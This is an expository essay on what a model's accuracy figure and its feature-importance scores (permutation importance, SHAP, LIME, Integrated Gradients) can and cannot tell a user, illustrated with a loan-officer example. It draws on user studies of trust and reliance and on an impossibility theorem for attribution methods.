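# What users can and cannot infer from model accuracy figures and feature-importance scores alone

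## What the accuracy figure and the importance scores measure

A machine-learning model is a program, fitted to past cases, that predicts an outcome from a set of inputs called features. Lenders use such models to predict who will repay a loan. Many models are too complex for a person to follow from input to output, so developers commonly give users two summaries instead: a figure for how often the model is right, and a chart of how much each feature mattered. Researchers call the chart an explanation, and the field that produces such charts explainable AI. Both summaries have exact definitions, but neither measures whether a user should believe the explanation.

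Consider an invented but ordinary case. A loan officer's screen shows a prediction for each applicant, "will repay" or "will default". Beside it stand the words "85% accurate on 400 held-out cases" and a chart with five bars of these lengths:

| Feature | Importance |
|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.09 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.06 |
| Income | 0.04 |
| Loan amount | 0.02 |
| Years in current job | 0.01 |

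### Accuracy and the base rate

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct predictions on test cases that the developers kept out of training. Here the model got 340 of the 400 right. Keeping cases back matters because a flexible model can memorise its training cases and score well on them without learning patterns that apply to new applicants.

The accuracy figure means little without the base rate, the share of cases that have a given outcome. If 280 of the 400 borrowers repaid, the base rate is 70%, and a bank could be right 70% of the time by predicting repayment for everybody. The model, at 85%, gets 60 more predictions right. If 360 borrowers had repaid, predicting repayment for everybody would be right 90% of the time, and a model with 85% accuracy would do worse.

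That can happen with figures that look excellent. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani built a deliberately unfair model to predict who passes the US bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everybody else would pass, and it was 93.7% accurate. Predicting a pass for everybody would have been 94.8% accurate.

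An accuracy figure can understate a model's skill as well as overstate it. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses a German credit dataset in which 70% of cases are positive. Its model correctly classified about 69% of the positive cases and 73% of the negative ones. Weighting those rates by the share of each class gives an overall accuracy of about 70%. Approving every applicant would score the same but identify none of the negative cases.

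### Importance scores

An importance score is a number that represents how much a feature mattered to a model. Global scores, like those in the officer's chart, describe the model's behaviour over a whole set of cases. Local scores describe one prediction, such as the refusal of one applicant. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that a feature may matter globally but not in a given case, or vice versa. According to *Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect* (2023), a score for a single case depends on the model, the input and the method that computes it. A bar chart that doesn't name its method is therefore hard to interpret, especially since the common methods use different units.

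The officer's chart shows permutation importance. The recipe in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, begins by measuring the model's score $s$ on a dataset, here its accuracy on the 400 held-out cases. The program then shuffles one column, so that each applicant gets some other applicant's number of late payments while everything else stays put, and measures the score again. After $K$ shuffles the importance of feature $j$ is

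$$i_j = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j}$$

where $s_{k,j}$ is the score after the $k$-th shuffle. If shuffling late payments brings accuracy down from 0.85 to 0.76 on average, late payments get 0.09, or 36 cases in 400. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer a ratio, which they call model reliance: the model's expected error after the shuffle divided by its expected error before. For late payments that would be 0.24 / 0.15 = 1.6, and a ratio of 1 would mean that scrambling the feature made no difference. In either form the score belongs to one fitted model. scikit-learn warns that a feature of low importance to a bad model could be very important to a good one.

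SHAP values (the name stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations) are local. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built them on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the members of a coalition. SHAP has become one of the most widely adopted methods of explanation, and people often treat its output as authoritative, as Hwang et al. (2026) observe in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. In this use the coalition's members are the features, and what they divide is the gap between the model's prediction for one applicant and its average prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The calculation adds features one at a time, notes how far each addition moves the expected prediction, and averages over every possible order. With $M$ features,

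$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\bigl(v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R)\bigr)$$

where $R$ runs over the $M!$ orders and $S_R$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in order $R$.

Suppose a model with two yes-or-no features predicts a repayment probability of 0.90 for applicants with neither late payments nor high debt, 0.70 for those with late payments only, 0.80 for those with high debt only, and 0.40 for those with both. A quarter of applicants fall into each group, so the average prediction is 0.70. An applicant with both problems gets 0.40, leaving a gap of −0.30 to divide between the two features. If we knew only about the late payments, we would expect a prediction of 0.55, the average of 0.70 and 0.40. If we knew only about the debt, we would expect 0.60, the average of 0.80 and 0.40.

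| Order | Late payments | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments first | 0.70 to 0.55: −0.15 | 0.55 to 0.40: −0.15 |
| High debt first | 0.60 to 0.40: −0.20 | 0.70 to 0.60: −0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | −0.175 | −0.125 |

The two values add up to −0.30, as they must. Lundberg and Lee call this property "local accuracy", which is confusing because it has nothing to do with whether the model is right about borrowers. A SHAP value also doesn't predict what would happen if the applicant changed. Without the late payments, this applicant's prediction would rise from 0.40 to 0.80, an increase more than twice as large as one might expect from the SHAP value of −0.175.

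For a linear model whose features vary independently, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with an average income therefore gets an income score of zero, however large the income coefficient is. To make a global chart, developers can average the absolute SHAP values over many cases.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, also explains single predictions, but it does so by approximating the model with a simpler one. It makes many altered copies of the case (for a text, by deleting random words) and records the model's output on each. It then fits a simple model, typically a linear one with few features, to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The weights in the simple model are the importance scores. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises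 $L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $L$ measures how badly $g$ approximates the real model $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the case $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. If $f$ is highly non-linear even close to $x$, there may be no linear model that approximates it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the quality of the approximation and showing it to the user.

### Faithful, stable, true of the world

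When the officer asks whether the chart is reliable, "reliable" can mean at least three things, and a chart can be reliable in one sense but not in another.

A faithful explanation correctly describes what the model does, whether or not the model is right about borrowers. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an unfaithful explanation that cites employment stability when the credit model does not use it. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that human judgement cannot establish faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

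Jacovi and Goldberg add that better decisions by users cannot establish faithfulness either. They describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would find the highlighted content words more convincing, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from the model. For example, researchers can erase the features that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation method will pass such tests on every input, and they want researchers to grade faithfulness on a scale.

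An explanation is stable if it changes little when someone retrains the model, reruns the method or slightly alters the input, so showing stability requires repeated runs. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) refitted models on 100 random splits of each of a range of datasets and compared the feature rankings. They found no association between prediction accuracy and ranking stability. They treat stability as necessary for reliability, which they define as closeness to the truth. It can hardly be sufficient, because a program that gave every model the same importance scores would be perfectly stable.

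Importance scores can be unstable because of the explanation method or because the model itself changed. If two runs of approximate SHAP on the same model and data produce different sets of important features, as in another of the credit examples in Martens and colleagues, at least one set misdescribes the model. Charts from two retrained models may differ even though each is faithful to its own model.

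The officer may care less about the model than about borrowers. Martens and colleagues express the difference as two questions, "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". Users tend to care more about the second. In *Sibyl* (2021), a study of machine learning in high-stakes decisions, users mostly wanted explanations that were accurate about the case at hand.

Importance scores can describe a model faithfully without showing which features matter in the data. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% held-out accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were in the atheism class. The explanation may be an excellent description of the classifier, but it is useless as an account of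 what makes a text atheist. Higher accuracy would not necessarily help. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) concludes that even a model that predicts the data perfectly may have importance scores that don't reflect how important the features are in the data.

Calculating SHAP scores also involves a choice between describing the model and describing the world. In the hand calculation, late payments and debt were independent, so there was only one sensible way to average over the unknown feature. When features are correlated, the calculation can either break the correlation and let the unknown feature vary freely, or keep the correlation and use the known features to estimate the unknown one's likely values. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods on a model of five-year mortality that did not use body mass index.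 Breaking the correlation gave body mass index a score of zero, while keeping it gave the index some importance because the index is correlated with features that the model did use.

They then tried both versions on tasks with different aims. The first test required only a loan-default model and its data. They set each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values, one after another, and the predicted odds of default fell far more when the ranking came from the version that breaks correlations. For the second test, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes in a cancer dataset, so they knew the true causes, and the version that keeps correlations recovered more of the 40. A bank could not run this second test on its borrowers because it does not know the true causes of default.

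### Trust and reliance

Trust is what a user says or feels about a model, and reliance is whether the user follows its predictions. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) takes the distinction from Lee and See, who defined trust as an attitude. Researchers have to ask users about their trust, usually with rating scales, but they can observe reliance directly, for instance by recording how far a person's estimate moves towards the model's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. A loan officer ordered to follow the model is in that position.

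Overreliance means following a wrong prediction, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Overreliance, like reliance in general, is a behaviour, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that it is typically unintentional. An officer who accepted all 400 test predictions would be right 340 times and would overrely 60 times. Although that record is respectable, Raees and Papangelis would not call it appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

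Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed from trusting a single prediction enough to act on it. The 85% accuracy figure is mainly relevant to the first kind of trust. To act on one prediction, the officer would want some reason to think that this applicant resembles the 340 cases the model got right rather than the 60 it got wrong.

### The claim at issue

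The thesis is that an accuracy figure and a set of importance scores do not, by themselves, let a user judge which explanation is reliable. Several papers come close to this claim. Gan and colleagues ask which interpretation, if any, people can trust when methods give different ones, and they conclude that accuracy is not a proxy for stability. *But Are You Sure?* asks the same question about competing models and says that good performance does not make a model's explanation representative of the process behind the data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) says it is better to acknowledge uncertainty than to report one model's explanation as the only correct answer.

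Accuracy measures how often a model's predictions match outcomes. The explanation isn't part of that calculation, so the 85% would stay the same if the officer's screen showed a different chart. The importance chart comes from applying one method to one model, and it doesn't show what another method, or another equally accurate model, would have produced.

Both measures still support some conclusions. A nonzero permutation importance shows that the model uses the feature, because shuffling a feature that the model ignores could not change its predictions. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) argues that low accuracy is strong evidence that a model has not captured the process behind the data, although high accuracy does not show that it has.

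The words "by themselves" also matter, because readers may have relevant knowledge that the display does not provide. Anyone who has read a newsgroup, for example, can see that "Posting" is a poor reason to call a text atheist. A loan officer with ten years in the job also has some knowledge of this kind, and how much it helps is partly a question for experiment.

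## What a stated accuracy supports, and how people respond to it

The 85% on the loan officer's screen is an estimate from 400 test cases. Another 400 applicants from the same population would have produced a slightly different figure. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{400}} \approx 0.035$$

so the test is compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 81.5% to 88.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases. With only 20 cases, 17 of them right, the accuracy is still 85%, but an exact 95% interval runs from about 62% to 97%. That second interval is worth remembering, because people who judge a model by watching it work often watch about 20 cases.

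### Two models with 85% accuracy

Suppose that the base rate is 80%, so that 320 of the 400 test borrowers repaid. The model then gets only 20 more predictions right than approving everybody would. Whether those 20 are worth having depends on the kind of errors the model makes, and very different mixtures of errors produce the same 85%. These are the two extremes:

| | Lenient model | Strict model |
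|---|---|---|
| Defaulters it catches, of 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Good borrowers it refuses, of 320 | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| "Will default" predictions that are right | 20 of 20 (100%) | 80 of 140 (57%) |
| "Will repay" predictions that are right | 320 of 380 (84%) | 260 of 260 (100%) |

Suppose the bank earns 1 unit on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 5 on a default. It would lose 80 units by approving everybody, earn 20 with the lenient model and earn 260 with the strict model. If it lost only half a unit on a default, it would earn 280 by approving everybody, 290 with the lenient model and 260 with the strict model, so approving everybody would be better than using the strict model.

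Sampling error also affects the two models differently. The lenient model gets 20 cases right that the approve-everybody rule gets wrong, and the reverse never happens, so its advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance. The strict model gets 80 cases right that the rule gets wrong, but gets 60 wrong that the rule gets right. Its net advantage is also 20 cases, but the 95% margin of error is about 23, so the test doesn't rule out that the strict model is no more accurate than the rule.

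Laypeople seem to care which errors a model makes. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes a survey by Kay, Patel and Kientz about four hypothetical applications, such as electricity monitoring. When respondents judged whether a classifier performed acceptably, they tended to give more weight to recall (for a model that predicts default, the share of defaulters it catches) than to precision (the share of its "will default" predictions that are right). The balance varied with the application. Users cannot calculate either quantity from an accuracy figure, even if they know the base rate.

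### Subgroups, single applicants and new data

An average over 400 people can hide poor accuracy for some of them. If 40 of the test borrowers were self-employed, the model could have been right about 320 of the other 360 (89%) but only 20 of the self-employed (50%), and the total would still be 340. The bar-exam model of Correll and colleagues, which predicted that every Black man would fail, is an extreme case of this problem. Publishing a separate figure for the self-employed would help, but with 40 cases its margin of error would be about 15 points either way.

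The officer could treat 85% as the chance that the prediction for an applicant is right if she knew only that the case came from the tested population. But she always knows the prediction too. If it is "will default", the chance that it is right could be 57% or 100%, according to the table. Details about the applicant would change the chance again, which is why some systems display a confidence score with each prediction.

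The most serious gap is between the test data and later applicants. Yin and colleagues warn that the cases used to train and evaluate a model may look very different from those it is later used on. This is almost unavoidable in lending, since a bank has repayment records only for people it lent to. Testing a model on those records doesn't show how accurate it is for the kind of applicant the bank used to turn away.

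A simple change in the base rate can greatly change a model's accuracy. Suppose that in a recession only 60% of borrowers repay, while each model still recognises defaulters and good borrowers at the rates in the table. The lenient model, which catches a quarter of defaulters, falls to 70% accuracy. The strict model, which catches every defaulter and recognises 81% of good borrowers, rises to 89%. An officer who knew only that both models were 85% accurate could not have predicted whether either one's accuracy would rise or fall.

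People may not check whether a model's training data are relevant unless prompted. Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward showed participants pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend and asked which they preferred. Participants mostly relied on the size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy, and less often considered whether the data were relevant.

### One try and many tries

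A score from one run of a test can also hide inconsistency. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four close variants.

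The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the score requiring only one success was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than the score requiring consistency.

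A model's accuracy on a single try doesn't show whether it fails the same questions every time. A model with 97% accuracy might always fail the same 3% of questions. If tried four times, it would then get 97% of questions right every time. Or it might have a 3% chance of failing any question on any try, in which case it would get only about 88.5% of questions right on all four tries. Someone who wants to automate a task needs to know which kind of model they have, because they could learn which questions to keep away from the first kind.

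The size of the gap partly reflects how Kelly and colleagues chose their questions. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so an ordinary sample of easy questions would probably produce a smaller gap. The errors were also unevenly spread, with visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports two models' results on 25 engineering problems. The margins of error on their first-run scores overlapped, which would normally be a reason to treat the models as equally good. However, GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 problems in all three runs, while GPT-6-Sol solved only 16 in all three runs.

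A typical loan model differs in that it always gives the same applicant the same prediction. The comparable question for the loan officer is whether two nearly identical applicants, with only a trivial difference in income, get the same prediction. She can't learn this from a test on 400 unrelated applicants.

### Stated accuracy and twenty observed cases

Yin and colleagues ran three experiments on how much people read into an accuracy figure. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, predict the outcomes of real speed dates. For each one, participants read a profile, guessed whether the person would want to see their date again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer.

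The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some read that the model's accuracy on a large set of speed daters was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others saw no figure. The figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on 500 held-out people. The experiment used 40 dates on which all four models made the same predictions, so differences between the groups could come only from the stated accuracy. After 20 dates, each participant saw a summary of their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%, and then went on to the other 20.

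Yin and colleagues recorded how often people's final answers agreed with the model's, and how often people who had first disagreed with the model switched to its answer. They call both measures trust, though strictly both measure reliance. They also asked participants to rate their trust from one to ten.

Before the feedback, participants who saw a higher figure relied on the model more. The stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation among participants in switching, 3.6% in agreement and 4.9% in rated trust. People who saw 90% or 95% behaved alike, as did those who saw 60%, 70% or no figure, so reliance seemed to rise in a step rather than gradually. A ten-cent bonus for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

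Feedback on twenty dates removed most of the influence of the stated accuracy, which came from a much larger test. The stated accuracy still had an effect, but it now accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in switching and less than 1% in the other two measures.

The second experiment, with 757 participants, varied the accuracy people observed. When the model got all of the first 20 dates right, participants who had read "90%" kept relying on it more than those who had read "60%". When it got only 11 right (55%), the stated figure no longer made a significant difference. The third experiment, with 1,042 participants, tested every combination of a stated accuracy of 50% or 90% and an observed accuracy of 55%, 80% or 100%. Everyone saw the same predictions in the second half. Observed accuracy affected reliance at both stated levels. Unlike in the second experiment, the stated figure still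 had an effect when observed accuracy was 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the wider gap between 50% and 90% made this effect easier to detect.

Whether people are wrong to give 20 cases so much weight depends on what they saw. A model with 90% accuracy would get 11 or fewer of 20 right less than once in 10,000 times, so a participant who had read "90%" and then saw 55% had good reason to think that the stated figure did not apply to these dates, and it was sensible to ignore it. An observed 80% is much weaker evidence that the stated figure does not apply. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 about 13% of the time, and a model that is right 70% of the time will get 16 or more about 24% of the time, so the 20 dates hardly distinguish the two. If they were a fair sample of the same population as the 500 held-out cases, pooling the evidence would lower the estimate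 for the 90% model only to 89.6%.

So the participants who saw 80% probably gave too much weight to their own observations, unless they doubted that the original test was relevant to these dates. Yin and colleagues note that relying on one's own experience is useful when test data and real cases differ, but that an unlucky run of early errors could turn people against an accurate model. The officer may also wait years to learn whether a loan went bad, so her first 20 observed outcomes will arrive slowly, and she will see none for the applicants she refuses.

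Participants who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate, and then learned that its observed accuracy was 80%, agreed with it more on average after this feedback. Comparing the two accuracies cannot explain the increase. Yin and colleagues think that people were comparing the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants (3.4%) had done at least as well as the model on the first 20 dates. The analysis was exploratory, and when the stated accuracy was 90% but the observed accuracy was 55%, participants who had done even worse than the model did not reliably follow it more.

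If this explanation is right, the participants were asking whether the model was more accurate than they were, which is a better question than whether 80% is good. Someone choosing between their own judgement and a model's needs to know which is right more often, and the stated accuracy tells them only how often the model is right. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make predictions themselves before they use a model, so that they can find out how accurate they are.

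### Accuracy beside a confidence score

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the same speed-dating task to test how people respond to several indicators of performance at once. Each of the model's predictions came with a confidence score, the model's estimate of the chance that the prediction was correct. The 1,224 participants worked in eight groups, one for each combination of low (0.5 to 0.8) or high (0.8 to 1) confidence, a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, and an observed accuracy of 55% or 95% on the first 20 dates. On the last 20 dates, every group saw the same yes-or-no predictions.

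The table lists the effects on those last 20 dates, after the feedback, in Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| What rose | Stated accuracy, 60% to 90% | Observed accuracy, 55% to 95% | Confidence, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that a prediction is right | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
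| Agreement with the model | 0.15 | 0.35 | no clear effect |
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.19 | 0.75 | no clear effect |
| Rated trust | 0.10 (could be zero) | 0.77 | no clear effect |

High confidence scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but didn't reliably make them follow the predictions. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that participants may have treated accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They also suspect anchoring, because participants reported their belief as a number between 0 and 1 just after seeing a confidence score on the same scale, and may have based their answer on that score without acting on it.

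Stated accuracy had a small but fairly consistent effect. Before the feedback, among participants working with the model that was really 55% accurate on the first 20 dates, raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% raised the average belief that a prediction was correct by 2.7 percentage points. The increase would have been 30 points if they had taken the figures at face value. High confidence scores moved the same belief by 7.2 points.

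Observed accuracy had the largest effect on every measure except belief, although it was based on only 20 cases. After the feedback, a higher stated accuracy increased switching and rated trust only if the observed accuracy was high, much as in Yin and colleagues' second experiment.

### A stated accuracy of 50%

People in the speed-dating experiments at least responded in the right direction. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) found a response that is harder to defend. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. In each condition, 80 participants judged 20 reviews each. Half the reviews in the dataset were fake, and people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, while the model was right 87% of the time.

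Participants who saw the model's predictions without any accuracy figure were right 61.9% of the time. Adding the statement that the model had "an accuracy of approximately 87%" raised this to 74.6%, still well below what they would have scored by always following the model. The accurate figure helped here because the model was much better than they were.

Lai and Tan then replaced 87% with false figures of 70%, 60% and 50% without changing the predictions. Participants relied on the model only slightly less as the stated figure fell. Even with a stated 50%, they followed the model significantly more often than participants who saw no figure. A model that is right half the time on a question with two equally common answers provides no information, so participants who believed the figure should have ignored the predictions. Lai and Tan connect the result to earlier research showing that ordinary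 people, and even doctors, have trouble interpreting and acting on numbers. Another possible reason is that any accuracy figure suggests somebody has tested the system, which may reassure people whatever the result.

Explaining the percentage as a frequency removed the effect. Lai and Tan added for some participants that 50% accuracy "means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times". These participants relied on the model about 10% less than those who saw only the percentage, and Lai and Tan could not distinguish their reliance from that of participants who saw no accuracy statement. This fits older findings that people understand uncertainty better as frequencies than as probabilities. Lai and Tan tried the frequency wording only with stated accuracies of 50% and 60%, so they did not test whether "correct 87 out of 100 times" would help people make better use of a good model or just make them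 more cautious.

The speed-dating results don't confirm that showing people any accuracy figure raises their reliance on a model. Yin and colleagues had about 400 people at each level of stated accuracy, and those who saw "60%" relied on the model about as much as those who saw no figure. The results may differ because the speed-dating participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the model's, while the people judging hotel reviews saw the model's prediction together with the review and may have had little opinion of their own to compare with it. It seems safer to conclude that a poor accuracy figure sometimes raises reliance than that it always does.

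### Experiments in which the figure made no difference

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used the hotel reviews again with a similar model, but participants first completed a tutorial with written guidelines for spotting fake reviews and ten worked examples. One experiment divided 480 people into six groups of 80, each given a different amount of help. The group with the most help saw the model's prediction, coloured highlights on the important words, the guidelines, and a statement that the model was about 86% accurate. This group did not follow the model significantly more often than the group that had everything except the accuracy statement.

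This result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because the accuracy statement had much less room to increase reliance. In the 2019 experiment, highlighted words alone raised reliance about as much as the 87% figure did, and in this one everyone who saw a prediction also saw highlights. The model also happened to get all ten worked examples in the tutorial right, so participants had seen it score 100% before the task began.

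The groups were also too small to reliably detect a modest effect. With 80 people in each, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, but the effect of stated accuracy on agreement in the table above was only 0.15. An effect of that size could easily have been present in the tutorial experiment without reaching significance.

According to *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), He and colleagues also found in 2023 that stated accuracy had no significant effect on agreement or switching in a loan prediction task. Yin and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to tasks that need expertise or have high stakes. A loan officer's decisions about real money need more expertise and have higher stakes than the participants' speed-dating predictions, and she would use the model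 for months or years, while they used it for 40 predictions.

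## What importance scores determine about a model, and what they leave open

Suppose the loan officer's screen also shows SHAP values for the applicant. Income has a score of +0.04, so she may conclude that a higher income would have raised the predicted chance of repayment further. Years in current job has a score of zero, so she may conclude that more or fewer years would have made no difference.

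Researchers also use importance scores to draw conclusions about how a feature affects a model's output. The medical paper *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* states that positive attribution (a positive local importance score) means that "the feature generally increases the output of the model". A study of clinical trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) quote the clinical-trial study and prove that neither conclusion follows from the scores alone.

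### Two models with one feature

Both conclusions fail even for very simple models. If a model has only one feature, that feature's SHAP value is the whole difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction over a baseline dataset, usually the training data.

For the model $f(z) = z^2$ and a baseline of five cases with the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the outputs are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, and their average is 2. The case at −2 has an output of 4, which is 2 above the average, so its score is +2. Yet raising the feature from −2 to −1 lowers the output from 4 to 1.

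If the model is $f(z) = z$ and the baseline values are 0, 1 and 2, the average output is 1, so a case with $z = 1$ has a score of zero. Yet the output depends entirely on this feature and rises by one unit when the feature does.

The scores are correct in both examples. A SHAP value compares a case with the baseline, but the officer wants to compare the applicant with a slightly different version of the same applicant.

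In a model with several features, a feature can also get a SHAP score of zero because SHAP averages its contributions over the orders in which features are added, and positive contributions in some orders may cancel negative ones in others. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out this possibility in *Null importance* but know of no work that establishes how often it happens in practice.

### The impossibility theorem

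The theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues prove applies to any scoring method with two properties. The first, completeness, is the adding-up rule: for a model $f$, a case $x$ and cases $X$ drawn from the baseline, the scores satisfy

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

The second property, linearity, applies to models that add up a separate function of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. In such a model, each feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

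SHAP has both properties, at least in the common version that breaks the correlations between features. (The proof doesn't cover the version that keeps them, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result.) Integrated Gradients, a method often used for neural networks, also has both properties under mild conditions. It moves in a straight line from a baseline case $b$ to the actual case $x$, averages the model's slope in each feature along the way, and multiplies by the distance that the feature has moved:

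$$\phi_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \partial_j f\bigl((1-t)\,b + t\,x\bigr)\, dt$$

Here $\partial_j f$ is the slope in feature $j$, and $t$ is the fraction of the line covered. With a baseline of 0, the method gives a score of +4 to the case at −2 in the first example, so it has the same problem.

In the theorem, the user tests a hypothesis about the model. Suppose her null hypothesis is that the output rises with income near this applicant, and the alternative is that it falls. She applies a rule to the scores to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. The rule can be as complicated as she likes and can involve chance, such as a coin toss.

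The rule's specificity is the probability that she keeps the null hypothesis when it is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case figures, so a rule gets credit only for how well it does on the least favourable model in the class. The theorem is

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "falls" achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination than such guesses.

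The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. A single training case outside it is enough. The theorem also assumes that, whatever the behaviour near the case, the class of models includes some that continue it with straight-line pieces farther away. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet this last condition, but linear models do not.

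### Why the proof works

The proof keeps the model fixed near the case and attaches a sloping line outside that neighbourhood. This changes the average output over the baseline, and so the score, without changing any prediction nearby. The right slope can produce any score for any local behaviour.

For example, two models can give a case at $z = 0$ the same score even though one model's output falls and the other's rises between $z = -1$ and $z = 1$. The baseline here consists of the values 0 and 2. The first model outputs $-z$ everywhere. The second outputs $z$ up to $z = 1$, then drops by three units for each unit of $z$. Both output 0 at the case and −2 at $z = 2$, so each averages −1 over the baseline and gives the case a score of 0 − (−1) = +1.

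A rule that uses only the +1 score must reject "rising" with the same probability for both models. If that probability is 0.7, the rule is correct about the rising model with probability 0.3 and about the falling model with probability 0.7. These two probabilities of being correct add up to 1 for any such rule. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because one can build counterexamples in which the other features don't affect this feature's score.

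Conversely, two models can make the same predictions for an applicant and for similar applicants but have different importance scores, because their predictions differ for applicants very unlike this one. A difference between their importance charts therefore doesn't prove that the models would respond differently to a small change in this applicant's income.

### Experiments on eight datasets

Because a theorem about every model in a class could depend on models that nobody would train, Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments with neural networks trained in the ordinary way. They used five tables of data (the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria, and the age of abalone) and three sets of images (handwritten digits, clothing, and everyday objects). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed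 importance scores on 20 test cases.

To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's output. They then used the scores to answer two questions:

- Would the output be higher, on average, if the feature went up rather than down? The rule was to answer yes if the score exceeded a threshold.
- Was the output unusually sensitive to the feature? The rule was to answer yes if the size of the score, ignoring its sign, exceeded a threshold.

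They tried 40 thresholds for each question. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler local methods did much better on some of the tables: the plain gradient (the model's slope at the case), SmoothGrad (the average slope over slightly altered copies of the case) and LIME. On images, every method was close to guessing, even though the networks for handwritten digits were 99% accurate. High accuracy evidently doesn't make the scores a good guide to these questions.

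The result for the first question should be interpreted carefully because the rule ignores whether the feature is above or below its average. In a linear model where higher income raises the prediction, applicants with below-average incomes get negative SHAP values, even though raising their incomes would raise their predictions. If about half the cases are below average, the rule would be right only about half the time, even for such a simple model. A user who also checked whether each case was above or below average could get the direction right every time.

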